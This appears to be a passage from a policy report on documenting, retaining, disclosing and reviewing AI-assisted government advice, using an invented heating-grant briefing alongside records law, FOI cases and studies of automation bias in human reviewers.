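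People will enter something in a compulsory field, but it may not answer the question. Brandes separates four things a reviewer might want to know about a record. Conformance means that the required fields exist, are filled in and agree with each other, which software can check. Adequacy means that the answers are specific enough to use, which a reader has to judge. Fidelity means that the record is true, which no one can establish from the record alone. The merits are whether the decision was right. Even when a decision was wrong, a sufficient record helps people find the mistake.

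Brandes used invented records to show the limits of software checks. A check of basic structure rejected all 51 records that lacked a required section but accepted all 113 that had other planted defects, such as blank answers or a rule citing evidence that the record did not list. Three stricter checks, designed to catch those defects, caught all 113. They still passed a record that reported a split vote as unanimous. They also passed a truthful record of a badly applied rule, but there a reader who applied the rule to the listed evidence would have reached a different result and seen the error.

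One of the stricter checks flags any record written more than 24 hours after the decision it describes, because readers cannot tell a late record from a rationalisation. The ten questions are best used as a checklist. The arguments for them are good, but nobody has yet tested whether people find more errors with a sufficient record than with an ordinary file.

### An entry for the 12% claim

The table below is an invented entry for the heating-grant figure. It covers only one claim because a briefing may contain forty claims with different origins, and a general note that the officer "used AI" would not help anyone check a specific claim.

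| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim as first drafted | Narrower eligibility cut take-up by 12%. |
| Source passage | Final trial evaluation, page 31: take-up among households that still qualified fell from 50% to 44%. Copy saved. |
| Prompt | "What happened when anyone tried narrowing heating-grant eligibility before?" Asked by the policy officer, 9 March, 14:10. |
| System | Departmental assistant, with its exact model version, settings and standing instructions. |
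| Files the assistant retrieved | Final evaluation, an earlier draft and a regional newsletter. |
| Output | Full summary and available working, saved unedited. |
| Checker | A named economist who did not draft the briefing. Opened the evaluation on 10 March and recalculated the fall: 6 ÷ 50 = 12%. |
| Doubts | One region and a mild winter. The application form also became longer, so the rules may not explain the whole fall. |
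| Accepted wording | Take-up fell by 12% in the trial region during the trial. |
| Does not establish | The effect of the rules alone, or the likely effect nationally. |
| Review if | The evaluators correct or withdraw the report. |
| Relied on by | Briefing, paragraph 6, and the minister's decision of 16 March. |
| Objections to | The ministry's head of analysis. |

The check changed "cut" to "fell by" in the briefing and limited the claim to one region. The number was correct, so a reviewer who only compared figures would have approved the original sentence. The row for doubts also matters for the minister's limit of 5,000 households, because the plan passes by only half a percentage point.

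The last rows let the ministry find every decision that relied on the evaluators' report if the evaluators later correct it. A successor who searches for the figure will find its limits in the same entry. How long the ministry must keep the entry and who may read it depend on records and privacy law.

An entry like this might take an hour if the source is hard to find, so a ministry should reserve it for claims that could change the decision. The input test identifies these claims. If the recommendation stays the same whether a figure is 5% or 20%, a footnote to the source is enough.

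### Why rerunning a prompt may not reproduce an answer

An auditor who tries to verify the entry by typing the same prompt into the same assistant could get a different answer, even if everyone has been honest.

A language model writes text in small pieces. For each piece, it calculates the probability of many possible continuations, and the software usually picks one at random, favouring the more likely ones. If a summary involves 200 such choices and each has a 99% chance of coming out the same way again, the chance of an identical summary is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%. A setting called temperature controls how random these choices are, and at zero the software always picks the most likely continuation. Young set the temperature to zero and also fixed the seed, the number that starts the random process, to make the tests easier to repeat.

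Most office assistants do not give staff these controls, and even a temperature of zero does not guarantee the same text each time. Suppliers process many customers' requests together, and the grouping can change the rounding in the calculations. When two continuations are almost equally likely, a tiny rounding difference can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the text may then differ too.

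Changes around the model usually matter more. The supplier may have updated or withdrawn the version the officer used, or altered the hidden instructions that accompany every prompt. The assistant may have drawn on earlier messages in the same conversation. In the heating case it also searched shared files, and a colleague may since have deleted the draft or added a newer report. The entry therefore includes the retrieved files and the unedited output, so an auditor can check the claim against the saved source even if the model no longer exists.

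Rerunning the question can still show how stable an answer is. If the assistant gives the 12% figure in 19 of 20 attempts, the officer did not get it by chance. If the figure appears only three times, the other 17 answers may point to evidence the briefing left out. Neither result shows whether the figure is right, because a model can repeat the same mistake every time.

Brandes's ninth question allows a record to identify any part of a decision that cannot be repeated and give the reason, for example that the model has been retired or that the part depended on a reviewer's judgement. Readers then know which parts to check by other means.

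### Logs that reveal later changes

Checking the reasoning depends on the entry staying unchanged. Some practitioners surveyed by Chappidi et al. said their colleagues had adjusted or falsified records. Brandes summarises one account in which staff changed records in bulk before an audit and changed them back afterwards. An ordinary database may show no sign of such changes, especially if the people making them also run it.

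A hash-chained log makes such changes visible. A hash is a fingerprint that a standard program calculates from a piece of text. With SHA-256, a common method, the fingerprint is always 64 characters long, however long the text is. Changing a single comma produces a completely different fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to write a second text that matches the first one's. In the log, each fingerprint covers both the new entry and the fingerprint before it:

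Fingerprint of entry *n* = hash(entry *n* + fingerprint of entry *n* − 1)

Suppose the 12% claim is entry 212, and after the policy goes badly, someone deletes the remark about the longer application form from that entry. The fingerprint of entry 212 will no longer match the one recorded in entry 213, and a program that recalculates the chain will find the mismatch.

A person who controls the whole log can defeat this check by recalculating every fingerprint from entry 212 onwards, which takes seconds and makes the altered chain look consistent. To guard against this, the ministry can send its newest fingerprint to the national audit office every evening. The fingerprint is only 64 characters long and reveals nothing about the contents. When the auditors visit, they recalculate the chain up to that evening and compare the result with the copy they hold. If the two differ, someone has changed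 an earlier entry. The same comparison would have exposed the bulk changes before the audit if an outside body had held a fingerprint of the originals.

The chain protects entries only once the ministry has deposited the fingerprint outside the ministry. If deposits are daily, someone could rewrite that day's entries before the deposit without leaving a trace. The chain also cannot restore deleted text, so the ministry needs backups. The ministry may later have to delete documents containing personal information by law, so it is better to keep them outside the chain and store only their fingerprints in it.

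A hash chain shows that an entry has not changed since it was deposited, but it does not show that the entry was true. If an officer at West Midlands Police had logged the invented West Ham match as the result of a Google search, the chain would have preserved that mistake. It would also have preserved Brandes's false record of a unanimous vote.

A chain also cannot reveal what nobody entered. If an official asks a chatbot a question on a personal phone, the sequence will show no gap. Brandes cites research showing that a log written only by the organisation under audit cannot prove that nothing is missing. The best remedy is a second record kept by someone else. If the supplier billed the ministry for 340 queries in March and the ministry's log contains 312, an auditor can ask about the other 28. Neither record would include questions asked on a personal phone.

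## What must officials keep, and who may see it?

A ministry could write a good entry for the 12% claim and then lawfully delete it or withhold it from outsiders. Records laws determine what officials must keep and for how long, and freedom-of-information laws determine who may see it. Most of these laws predate chatbots, so archivists and courts must decide how they apply to a question that an official types into one.

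### The US National Archives memo

The National Archives issued its guidance on AI and the Federal Records Act on 21 August 2026. The act requires agencies to document their decisions adequately, but not everything they write is a record. Information is a record only if the agency made or received it in the course of public business. The agency must also have preserved it, or have reason to, because of its content or its value as evidence of what the government did.

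An AI prompt or answer is more likely to be a record if the agency used it in official business, relied on it in a decision, circulated it, integrated it into its systems, controlled it, or must keep it for legal or business reasons. The National Archives does not rank these six factors, and each agency applies them itself.

Under the memo, saved prompts are likely to be records if staff circulate them or use them for official purposes beyond "personal convenience". Answers are likely to be records if staff save them in an agency system and use them for official business. The agency has not necessarily "received" an answer that stays on ChatGPT's or Claude's servers. Someone has to download it, or capture it in an agency system some other way, and use it officially.

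Audit trails get less protection. An agency may log everything its employees do in an AI system, but the log does not become a federal record just because it is kept there. It becomes one if, for example, the agency captures it and uses it in an investigation. A log that could show whether something went wrong may therefore have no protection until someone suspects a problem.

Agencies have clearer duties to keep records of an AI system's procurement and testing than records of its answers. An auditor may therefore find the contract and test results for an AI assistant, but not the answer it gave a policy officer.

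The memo gives two scenarios. In the first, an employee researching a white paper asks an AI system some early questions with its history feature on. She then changes the paper's focus and never saves, shares or uses the answers, so they are likely not records. In the second, a security department suspects an employee of misusing resources and captures the log of that person's AI use for its investigation. The log becomes a record because the agency's rules require such material to be kept in the case file. Neither scenario covers the more common case of an official who uses an answer without saving it.

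Even when AI material is a record, the agency may not have to keep it for long. Officials may destroy a "transitory" record as soon as they no longer need it. A record is transitory if they need it for less than 180 days and not for any financial or legal obligation. They may destroy an "intermediary" record, one they used to create a later record, once the later record exists. The retention schedule that the memo cites has been stricter, because it has excluded records needed as evidence of decision-making, a condition the memo does not mention.

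### The heating-grant summary under the memo

If the heating ministry were a US agency, the status of the assistant's summary would depend on what the policy officer did with it.

| What the officer did | Likely status of the summary |
|---|---|
| Read it and dropped the subject | Not a record |
| Copied the 12% into the briefing and left the summary in the chat window | Unclear, because the officer relied on it but did not capture it |
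| Saved it to the shared folder and emailed it to an economist | A record, but possibly an intermediary one that the officer may delete once the briefing exists |
| Filed it with the briefing as evidence for the minister's decision | A record that the ministry keeps with the policy file |

In the second case, reliance on the summary helps make it a record, but the memo lists only answers that somebody captured and saved as likely records. If the officer used the department's own assistant, the ministry might argue either way. If the officer used a commercial chatbot, the summary would probably not be a record, even though the minister read the same figure and made the same decision.

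In the third case, the summary may disappear even though the officer was as careful as a good colleague would be, and the 12% would then have no traceable source. The ministry can avoid this by treating the summary as evidence for the decision rather than as an early draft of the briefing.

### The dispute over the memo

Ramzanali and Mullins (2026), in *Federal Employees’ AI Prompts Are Records … in Narrow Circumstances*, argue that agencies that fail to create records of their AI interactions effectively shield their decisions from oversight. An official who expects a lawsuit has a reason to leave an embarrassing answer in the chat window, and this may well be lawful under the memo. The agency also decides what counts as a record, even though an overseer would want to examine the agency's own conduct. Marcum (2026) makes a related complaint in a short social media post that prompts count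 as records only if agencies keep them on their own systems, and that there seems to have been no opportunity to comment on the policy.

There is a reasonable case for such limits. US records rules already let officials throw away rough notes that they never circulated or relied on, and an idle question to a chatbot is much like a rough note. If agencies had to file every such question, investigators would have far more to search through, and staff would have good reason to ask on their own phones instead. The memo also lets agencies set stricter rules where they need them. For example, an agency may require staff who use AI to search for documents under freedom-of-information law to keep their prompts, because it may later have to describe the search to a court.

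But this defence only covers material that nobody used. The exception for rough notes does not cover notes that an official relied on, nor should it cover an AI answer whose figure ends up in a minister's briefing. An agency could settle most of the dispute with an internal rule that anyone who uses an AI answer in a decision paper must save the prompt and the answer with the paper.

### How other governments handle the same material

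The National Archives of Australia's *Information management for records created using Artificial Intelligence (AI) technologies* treats all AI-generated content that an agency creates or receives as a Commonwealth record, which avoids argument over what counts as one. The agency then decides how long to keep the content based on its value and risk. Officials may destroy a draft transcript of a routine meeting once they have accepted and filed the formal minutes. They must keep outputs they rely on to support a decision, so an Australian ministry would have to keep the heating summary.

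Australia's rules on prompts are looser. Agencies generally don't need to keep prompts, but may have to if the resulting document is important or the matter is risky. If an agency decides it needs the prompts as evidence but cannot capture them, the National Archives of Australia advises it to consider whether to use AI for that task at all. When staff file an AI-written document that nobody has checked, they should mark it as AI-generated and unconfirmed. A successor who found an unchecked summary in the heating file would then at least know not to treat it as the ministry's own finding.

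In King County, which includes Seattle, prompts and results are public records if they relate to county business. The county's *Records Management Guidance Generative AI* (2026) sets the retention period by purpose. Material used to develop policies or budgets must be kept for six years, and material for staff meetings or internal reports for two. Material used for brainstorming, drafting or editing has no minimum period. The heating summary could fall under either "development of policies" or "drafting", so the officer's choice of label could determine whether it must be kept for six years or has no minimum period.

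By default, the county's software, Copilot Chat, deletes conversations after 30 days. To keep one longer, an employee must copy each prompt and result into another document by hand. Employees can also export results to Word, but that takes more steps and leaves out the prompts. A busy official can easily break a six-year retention rule by failing to save a conversation within the month. UNC School of Government's *The Intersection of Artificial Intelligence and the Public Records Act* explains that North Carolina officials have a similar duty, since prompts and AI-generated records fall under the state's ordinary retention schedules.

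The European Union's record-keeping rules apply to the AI system rather than the official's file. As Chappidi and colleagues describe it, the EU's AI Act requires those responsible for "high-risk" systems to document the systems' development, capabilities and limits, and to build in automatic logging. The final act requires the logs to be kept for at least six months. These duties do not apply yet. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for most listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

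The listed uses include deciding whether a person qualifies for essential public benefits, so a system that approved or refused households' applications for the heating grant would probably need logs. An assistant that helped the minister decide the eligibility rules probably would not, because it assesses a policy rather than a person. Auditors could end up with a log of every refusal but no log of the advice behind the rule that caused it.

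### Requests to see officials' prompts

The British government released part of a minister's chatbot history early in 2025, after a New Scientist journalist narrowed a request for it. In January the magazine asked for everything that Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, had typed into ChatGPT. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology withheld the history, according to its *Peter Kyle's ChatGPT history* (2025). City AM's *Tech secretary Peter Kyle asks ChatGPT about UK businesses, AI and podcasts* reports that the history included personal prompts. The magazine then asked only for prompts and responses from Kyle's official work, and the department disclosed them a month later in *Plain text copy of Peter Kyle's ChatGPT history* (2025).

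Kyle had asked a chatbot why small businesses were slow to adopt AI, which podcasts he should appear on to reach a wide audience, and what "antimatter" and "digital inclusion" meant. According to The New World's *Will this stop politicians from using AI?*, earlier requests for ministers' search histories had failed because a search does not produce new information. A chatbot writes new text in reply, so a question can become disclosable when a minister asks a chatbot instead of a search engine.

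A request can also fail because officials hold no relevant records. In the Scottish Government's *Scottish Ministers usage of ChatGPT*, officials reported that logs showed no visits to ChatGPT by ministers from government-managed devices, so they had no accounts to search. The government keeps those logs for six months, and the reply could not cover ministers' own phones.

In the United States, a requester must usually show that the material is a public record, after which the government can claim an exemption. The Colorado Freedom of Information Coalition's *Are the government's conversations with AI accessible under public records laws* (2026), by the media lawyer Steve Zansberg, reviews the first disputes over such requests. Reporters in Washington State obtained ChatGPT conversations from two cities and found that half of a letter from the mayor of Bellingham seeking funds for a Native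 American tribe was copied word for word from ChatGPT. The conversations also led to allegations of bid-rigging. Texas's transport department released many of its employees' conversations too.

Other public bodies have refused to release records of their AI use. Colorado Springs would not give a television station its mayor's chatbot conversations. According to the Freedom of the Press Foundation, the US Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) withheld more than 100 documents about how a Department of Government Efficiency team used AI to identify regulations to change or eliminate. HUD argued that both the prompts and what it called "deliberative AI input" were part of its protected internal discussions.

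When Zansberg's article appeared in September 2026, no court had published a decision on whether the public may see officials' chatbot conversations. Zansberg thinks existing principles strongly favour disclosure when the conversations concern official work. In the summary that Reason reproduced, he also expects poor retention, high costs and claims of privilege to limit what people obtain.

### The request for President Trump's chatbot records

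On 28 October 2026 Jamie Raskin and Robert Garcia, the senior Democrats on two committees of the US House of Representatives, wrote to President Trump about his use of AI. The letter, published by House Judiciary Committee Democrats (2026), asks him to preserve every prompt that he, his staff or his advisers submitted to a chatbot in the course of official duties, and the answers. The request covers ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Perplexity and Grok, which is made by Elon Musk's AI company.

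The letter followed a TIME report about an Oval Office meeting between Trump and Musk in December 2025. According to Cortellessa (2026), in *House Democrats Demand Trump Preserve Grok AI Chats After TIME Report*, an official who was there said that Trump spent hours asking Grok about his presidency and legacy. Trump reportedly asked how Venezuelans would react if the United States captured their president, Nicolás Maduro, and Grok replied that many would probably celebrate. US forces seized Maduro a few weeks later.

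The Korea Times' *Does White House ask AI to decide policy?* (2026) notes that no evidence has emerged that Grok's answer determined the operation. The full conversation would show how Trump worded his question, what else he asked, and whether Grok mentioned any risks. A historian or a congressional committee would need these details to judge how much the answer could have mattered. The conversation would not settle whether the answer determined the operation, since Trump may already have made up his mind.

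Raskin and Garcia also asked for a briefing by 11 November on security, classified information and outside companies' access to the conversations. A White House official told Politico that the administration keeps all records the law requires. That statement leaves open whether the administration thinks the law covers chatbot conversations.

The National Archives memo deals only with the Federal Records Act, so it does not answer that question. The Presidential Records Act covers documentary material that the president and his close advisers create or receive in carrying out official duties, so Raskin and Garcia have a good argument that it includes prompts. However, the Justice Department concluded in April 2026 that the act is unconstitutional. In May, Judge John Bates ruled that the White House must keep following it (Bloomberg Government, 2026, *White House Officials Must Comply with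 Presidential Records Act*). In October, an appeals court questioned the administration's case (Hallas, 2026, *Appeals court questions Trump push to own presidential records*).

Raskin and Garcia were in the minority when they wrote and could not compel an answer. Democrats have since won the House, so both are in line to chair their committees from January 2027, with the power to issue subpoenas. A subpoena will help only if somebody has kept the conversations. If Trump used Musk's account or device in the meeting, Musk's company may have the only copy.

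### Whether disclosure makes officials less candid

Governments have long argued that officials need some privacy to give frank advice. A junior analyst who expects their emails to appear in a newspaper may not tell the minister that a favourite policy is failing. US law therefore lets agencies withhold advice and opinions that precede a decision, under the deliberative process privilege. The privilege generally does not cover plain facts, and it ends when a document is 25 years old. British law has similar exemptions, but officials usually have to weigh them against the public interest in disclosure.

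HUD's claim stretches this reasoning. Releasing a language model's answer will not make its later answers more cautious. But the official's prompt can reveal what the official was thinking, and sometimes the answer reveals the prompt. In the heating case, the prompt and the answer were both largely factual, so the ministry would have little reason to withhold either. It would have a stronger case for withholding a prompt in which the officer tested an awkward objection to the minister's plan.

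The evidence that disclosure makes officials less candid is mixed. The House of Commons Justice Committee examined the claim in 2012, seven years after Britain's Freedom of Information Act took full effect, and could not conclude with any certainty that the act had this effect. The effect is hard to measure because officials who stop writing things down leave no documents to count.

The US Federal Reserve provided a better test. In 1993 members of its interest-rate committee learned that verbatim transcripts of their meetings existed, and the Fed then began publishing them five years after each meeting. The economists Stephen Hansen, Michael McMahon and Andrea Prat compared how members spoke before and after the change. Less experienced members prepared more thoroughly but also became more inclined to conform, and the economists thought the better preparation mattered more overall. But the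 members were senior people at formal meetings, and an official alone with a chatbot may react differently.

### What practitioners report about record-keeping

Keeping records can change behaviour even if the public never sees them. Chappidi and colleagues call this "accountability capture". An organisation has to reorganise work to make it recordable, and people then adapt to what the system records. Their example is employers that track attendance through entry cards. Some employees responded by tapping in, having a coffee and going home. Amazon then began to require visits of at least two hours, which meant also recording when people left.

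In a survey of 100 people who manage, build or use algorithmic systems, 58 agreed that record-keeping had changed their organisation, and 50 of those 58 considered the changes positive. One respondent said that employees "became more serious about the need for documenting what is relevant". In the heating ministry, the equivalent benefit would be that an officer opens the evaluation because the form requires a page number.

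Twenty-three respondents said that employees had resisted record-keeping or tried to evade it. Some staff lacked the technical skill to comply, and some disliked the change. People can evade record-keeping without falsifying anything, by delaying an entry, describing an event generously or avoiding the activities that the system records. One respondent said that resistance was strongest at first but that some colleagues still dodged the rules.

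Employers' use of the records may explain part of this. In the survey, 47% said their organisation used records to monitor or improve staff performance, and one respondent described an "Orwellian feeling". An officer who thinks a manager will count AI queries at the next appraisal has a reason to ask fewer, or to ask them elsewhere. A ministry could remove that reason by barring managers from using the logs for appraisals.

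The survey is weak evidence about government. Respondents came from an online recruitment platform, worked mainly in fields such as commerce, professional services and finance, and mostly had five years' experience or less. Only 14% said an outside government body, public-sector organisation or charity was among those operating their systems. The questions also covered algorithmic systems in general, not chatbots used for policy advice. The results give a ministry good reason to expect some evasion, but it cannot use them to estimate how much.

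### Protecting candour without losing the record

A government can restrict who sees a record, or when, without allowing officials to destroy it. With delayed release, the ministry keeps the prompts and drafts and publishes them after a fixed period, as the Federal Reserve does with its transcripts. Officials can speak more freely about current disputes, and historians eventually get the full file. But a five-year delay would be little use to a household that lost its heating grant, because the time limit for a legal challenge would have passed long before.

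Auditors with access would not have to wait. An audit office could read the officer's prompt the week after the decision and check whether the summary supported the briefing, without anything appearing in the press. But auditors can examine only a small share of decisions. The false citations in the US teen-pregnancy notices and in Deloitte's Australian report were discovered because a lawyer and an academic read published documents, and neither would have had access under an auditors-only rule.

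A ministry can also publish its reasons and sources but keep the drafts private. This would give outsiders the evaluation behind the 12% figure, which they most need to test the claim, while keeping an analyst's half-formed objections confidential. But the published reasons may leave out how the official obtained them. If the officer told the assistant that the minister wanted to narrow eligibility, and that influenced the answer, readers would not find out.

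For a decision like the heating grant, publishing the reasons and sources immediately seems the best starting point, because affected people can use them while they can still challenge the decision. The ministry could give auditors the prompts and outputs at the same time and release them to the public some years later. No government appears to have tested this combination for AI-assisted advice. A trial could compare teams under different access rules, counting the objections officials put in writing and the AI queries they make outside the official system.

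## What does human review catch, and who answers for the decision?

Saved prompts and sources help only if somebody examines them. Most rules on government AI leave that to the official who receives the output, on the assumption that the official will notice the AI's mistakes. In the heating-grant case, that official was the policy officer, who compared the briefing with the AI's summary, found that they matched, and never opened the evaluation.

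### The case against relying on a human check

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) surveys 41 laws, bills, guidance documents and manuals that give people a role in overseeing government algorithms. Some restrict decisions that a system makes alone, as the EU's data protection law does. Others let the system advise but leave the final decision to a person's discretion. The strictest call for "meaningful" oversight, which generally means that the person can override the system, understands how it works and considers all the relevant information.

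Green argues that people cannot reliably do any of this. An agency can escape a ban on solely automated decisions by having someone approve every output unread. People with real discretion often use it badly. Police in London judged a facial recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as they were. Judges in several US jurisdictions frequently overrode advice to release defendants before trial, and often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. Explanations may not help, since some studies found that they made people trust wrong recommendations more. Oversight is difficult partly because an agency usually adopts a system that does a task better than its staff, then asks the same staff to catch the system's mistakes.

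His second argument is that a human check reassures lawmakers and the public, which lets an agency adopt a system it could not otherwise defend. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult COMPAS, a commercial tool that predicts reoffending, as long as the score came with warnings and did not determine the sentence. It upheld Loomis's sentence partly because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green finds this contradictory, because a score is only useful if it can change a sentence, and then it has to be good enough to do so. The same problem arises when a ministry defends an AI summary by saying it only informed the minister.

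Green would replace this with what he calls institutional oversight. Before using an algorithm for high-stakes decisions, an agency would have to justify it in writing and provide evidence that the planned human checks work. The public would then review the justification, and the agency could proceed only with approval. Walter (2023), in a policy brief for the German research institute ZEW, recommends testing human oversight and not relying on it where it fails those tests.

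### Replies to the argument

Green also cites contrary evidence from an evaluation in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff who screen reports of child neglect overrode many of an algorithm's errors.

Much of his evidence also concerns predictions, such as whether a defendant will reoffend, which nobody can verify at the time, whereas an official can check a summary against its source. Schmitz and Bryson (2025) make a broader version of this reply in *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*, arguing that staff can check whether a system works correctly without understanding its inner workings. If a tool highlights the disputed points in two documents, for example, a reader can confirm that the two sides disagree about them. But to find a dispute that the tool missed, the reader would have to compare the documents in full, which is the work the tool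 was meant to save. The reply is therefore much stronger for false statements than for omissions.

Goldsmith and Yang (2024), in *Expanding Discretion and Accountability in the Context of AI*, are more optimistic. They expect AI to give officials more freedom and to help supervisors see how officials use that freedom. A system could find the relevant passage in a long regulation, or show a manager that officials treat similar people differently. They support this with a diagram and examples but no trial. Closer supervision could also drive staff to other tools, as the survey on record-keeping suggests.

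None of these replies addresses the political argument. An officer can correct every figure in the heating briefing without asking whether the ministry should have used an assistant that somebody had instructed not to question the cut.

### What happens when professionals get AI advice

Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc ran three experiments in the Netherlands in which participants assessed teachers using a prediction of each teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence. Some participants believed the prediction came from an algorithm, and others from a human expert. In the first two experiments, with 605 and 904 members of the public, participants were no more likely to follow the algorithm than the expert. In the second, they were more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, whether the prediction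 came from the algorithm or the expert. The researchers call this selective adherence.

The third experiment, with 1,345 civil servants, showed no selective adherence. It took place shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits affair, and the researchers suggest the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. If so, reviewers may do better while a failure is fresh in their minds, but a ministry should not assume the effect will last.

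*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, a study by the European Commission's research centre, tested whether human overseers prevent discrimination. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each professional saw 12 pairs of applicants for a job or a loan and chose one applicant from each pair. One group decided alone, one had advice from a "fair" model that ignored gender and nationality, and one had advice from a "generic" model that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told the last group that relying on the model might lead them to discriminate.

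Participants were as likely to follow the generic model as the fair one. Those without AI slightly favoured women. This preference disappeared with the fair model and became a preference for men with the generic model, which also led participants to discriminate against Italians. The generic model reversed the gender bias even though the advice influenced participants only weakly. Even when the model graded one applicant two points above the other, participants chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, although most would have earned more by always following the advice.

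Participants may have had a reason to follow the generic model, which was somewhat more accurate in tests (about 91% against 85%), because their pay depended on how well the chosen applicant performed. Professionals face similar pressures at work. In interviews, they put their company's interests before their own view of fairness and asked for better guidance on when to override the AI. The Commission's summary of the study, EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), concludes that individual oversight is not enough and recommends monitoring the outcomes of AI-assisted decisions.

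*LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment closest to an official consulting a chatbot, conducted in Los Angeles. The researchers wrote 770 difficult but realistic multiple-choice questions about benefit rules, with answers verified by experts. Caseworkers from non-profit organisations answered some of them, alone or with a chatbot's suggestions. The researchers varied the accuracy of these suggestions from 53% to 100%. Caseworkers alone got 49% right. With suggestions that were 96–100% accurate, they scored 27 percentage points higher, or about 76%.

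That is a large improvement, but caseworkers who had copied every suggestion would have scored at least 96%, so they must have rejected a lot of correct advice. They also accepted wrong advice, even on easy questions. An incorrect suggestion cut accuracy by two thirds on the questions that caseworkers without the chatbot answered best. Digital Government Hub's *Helping the Helpers*, a companion report, adds that the chatbot helped most with the hardest cases and that its use tended to decline during a 14-week pilot.

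Experience reduces the damage from wrong advice but does not eliminate it. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a test in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, which built trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced readers.

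### Why the results conflict

Some of these studies appear to show severe automation bias and others none, partly because they make different comparisons. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc asked whether people defer more to an algorithm than to a human expert, while the radiologist study compared wrong advice with correct advice. Both results would be true if people deferred too much to both machines and experts. The radiologist study is more relevant to a ministry, because a false figure does the same harm whether it came from an AI assistant or a consultant.

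A reviewer's own opinion also affects which errors they catch. *‘Just like I thought’* tested a mock predictive policing system on Dutch police officers, who trusted and followed recommendations that matched their professional intuition. Explanations had no effect on their trust. Officers like these could correct a bad recommendation that surprised them, but would probably miss one they already agreed with.

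People also defer more when an answer is harder to verify, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education. This may explain a more reassuring result from a hospital trial, reported in *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*. Researchers could barely tell the notes of doctors who had received a chatbot's assessment from the notes of doctors who had not, and took this as evidence that the doctors had not simply adopted the chatbot's text. But those doctors could question and examine the patient, while a policy officer may have only the summary.

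How much advice helps depends partly on the expertise of the person receiving it. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, a language model's suggestions improved the diagnoses of less experienced doctors but not those of specialists, and biased suggestions removed much of the gain. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* adds that results may depend on whether doctors have had training and how the AI fits into their work.

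It is less clear whether language models cause more automation bias than older systems. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) argues that language models' fluent explanations make their advice seem more credible. *Augmentation or erosion* calls a similar concern plausible but found no study that tested it directly.

### How many errors get through

Suppose 5% of a ministry's AI-assisted drafts contain a serious error and reviewers catch 60% of those. The other 40% get through, so 2% of all drafts still contain a serious error after review. The table applies the same arithmetic to 1,000 drafts under several hypothetical arrangements.

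| Arrangement | Wrong drafts before review | Wrong drafts after review |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer who catches 60% | 50 | 20 |
| Two such reviewers whose misses are independent | 50 | 8 |
| Two such reviewers whose misses have a correlation of 0.5 | 50 | 14 |
| A better AI system and one reviewer who catches 20% | 20 | 16 |

The last row shows what could happen as AI improves. A reviewer who used to see a serious error in one of every 20 drafts now sees one in every 50, and has less reason to stay alert. If the reviewer then catches only 20% of these errors instead of 60%, the ministry publishes 20% fewer of them, even though the new system makes 60% fewer.

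A second reviewer is most useful when the two reviewers work separately. Someone who can see that a colleague has already approved a draft may read it less carefully, and the colleague may have relied on the second check. With some exceptions, the EU's AI Act bars users of remote biometric identification, such as facial recognition, from acting on a match until two competent people have separately verified it. For a briefing, the second reviewer could get the claims and the sources but not the first reviewer's comments.

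### Measuring the reviewers

To do this arithmetic, a ministry needs to know what share of errors its reviewers catch. It can estimate that share by planting errors in old briefings, as it would to compare two AI models. If the reviewers find 30 of 50 planted errors, the estimated catch rate is 60%, although with a test this small the true rate could plausibly be between about 45% and 75%.

The share of planted errors that reviewers catch also helps to estimate how many real errors they miss. If they catch 60% of the planted errors and have found 30 real ones, there were probably about 50 real errors, and they missed about 20. This holds only if the planted errors are as hard to spot as the real ones. A made-up book title is easy to catch, and a ministry that plants only those will overrate its reviewers. Staff should know that these tests happen, and managers need to keep test copies away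 from live files so that a planted figure never reaches a minister.

Random sampling estimates how often finished decisions are wrong. Suppose officials decide 50,000 heating-grant applications with AI help, and a team checks 300 of the decisions, chosen at random, and finds no errors. If 1% of all the decisions were wrong, the chance of drawing 300 correct ones would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The error rate is therefore probably below 1%, but nearly 500 households could still have received a wrong decision. To lower that limit to 50 households, the team would need to check about 3,000 decisions and find no errors.

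The calculation assumes that the team recognises every error it sees. If it catches only 60%, the same clean sample is compatible with an error rate of about 1.7%, or 830 households. Sampling also suits repeated decisions better than single ones. The minister decides the eligibility rules once, so for policy work a ministry would have to sample individual claims from many briefings.

### Choosing which cases to check

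SNAP, the US programme that helps poor households buy food, combines random and targeted checks. Each month, state auditors draw a random sample of households, re-examine their files and interview them again. These audits produce an error rate for each state, and from October 2027 states with a rate of 6% or more must pay part of the cost of benefits. The sample measures errors but corrects few of them, so some states also have an experienced colleague check selected cases before any money goes out. One state projected that targeting these checks with three simple rules would cut its error rate by about a quarter.

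Chohlas-Wood (2026), in *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI*, simulated two ways of choosing what to check. In the first, a statistical model ranks cases by risk and a reviewer searches the riskiest ones. In the second, a language model reads every file and flags specific discrepancies, such as wages that do not match a payslip. Chohlas-Wood assumed that searching one part of a case takes ten minutes and has a 50% chance of correcting any errors there. He also assumed that 80% of flags identify real errors, and that checking a flag takes five minutes and corrects a real error 80% of the time.

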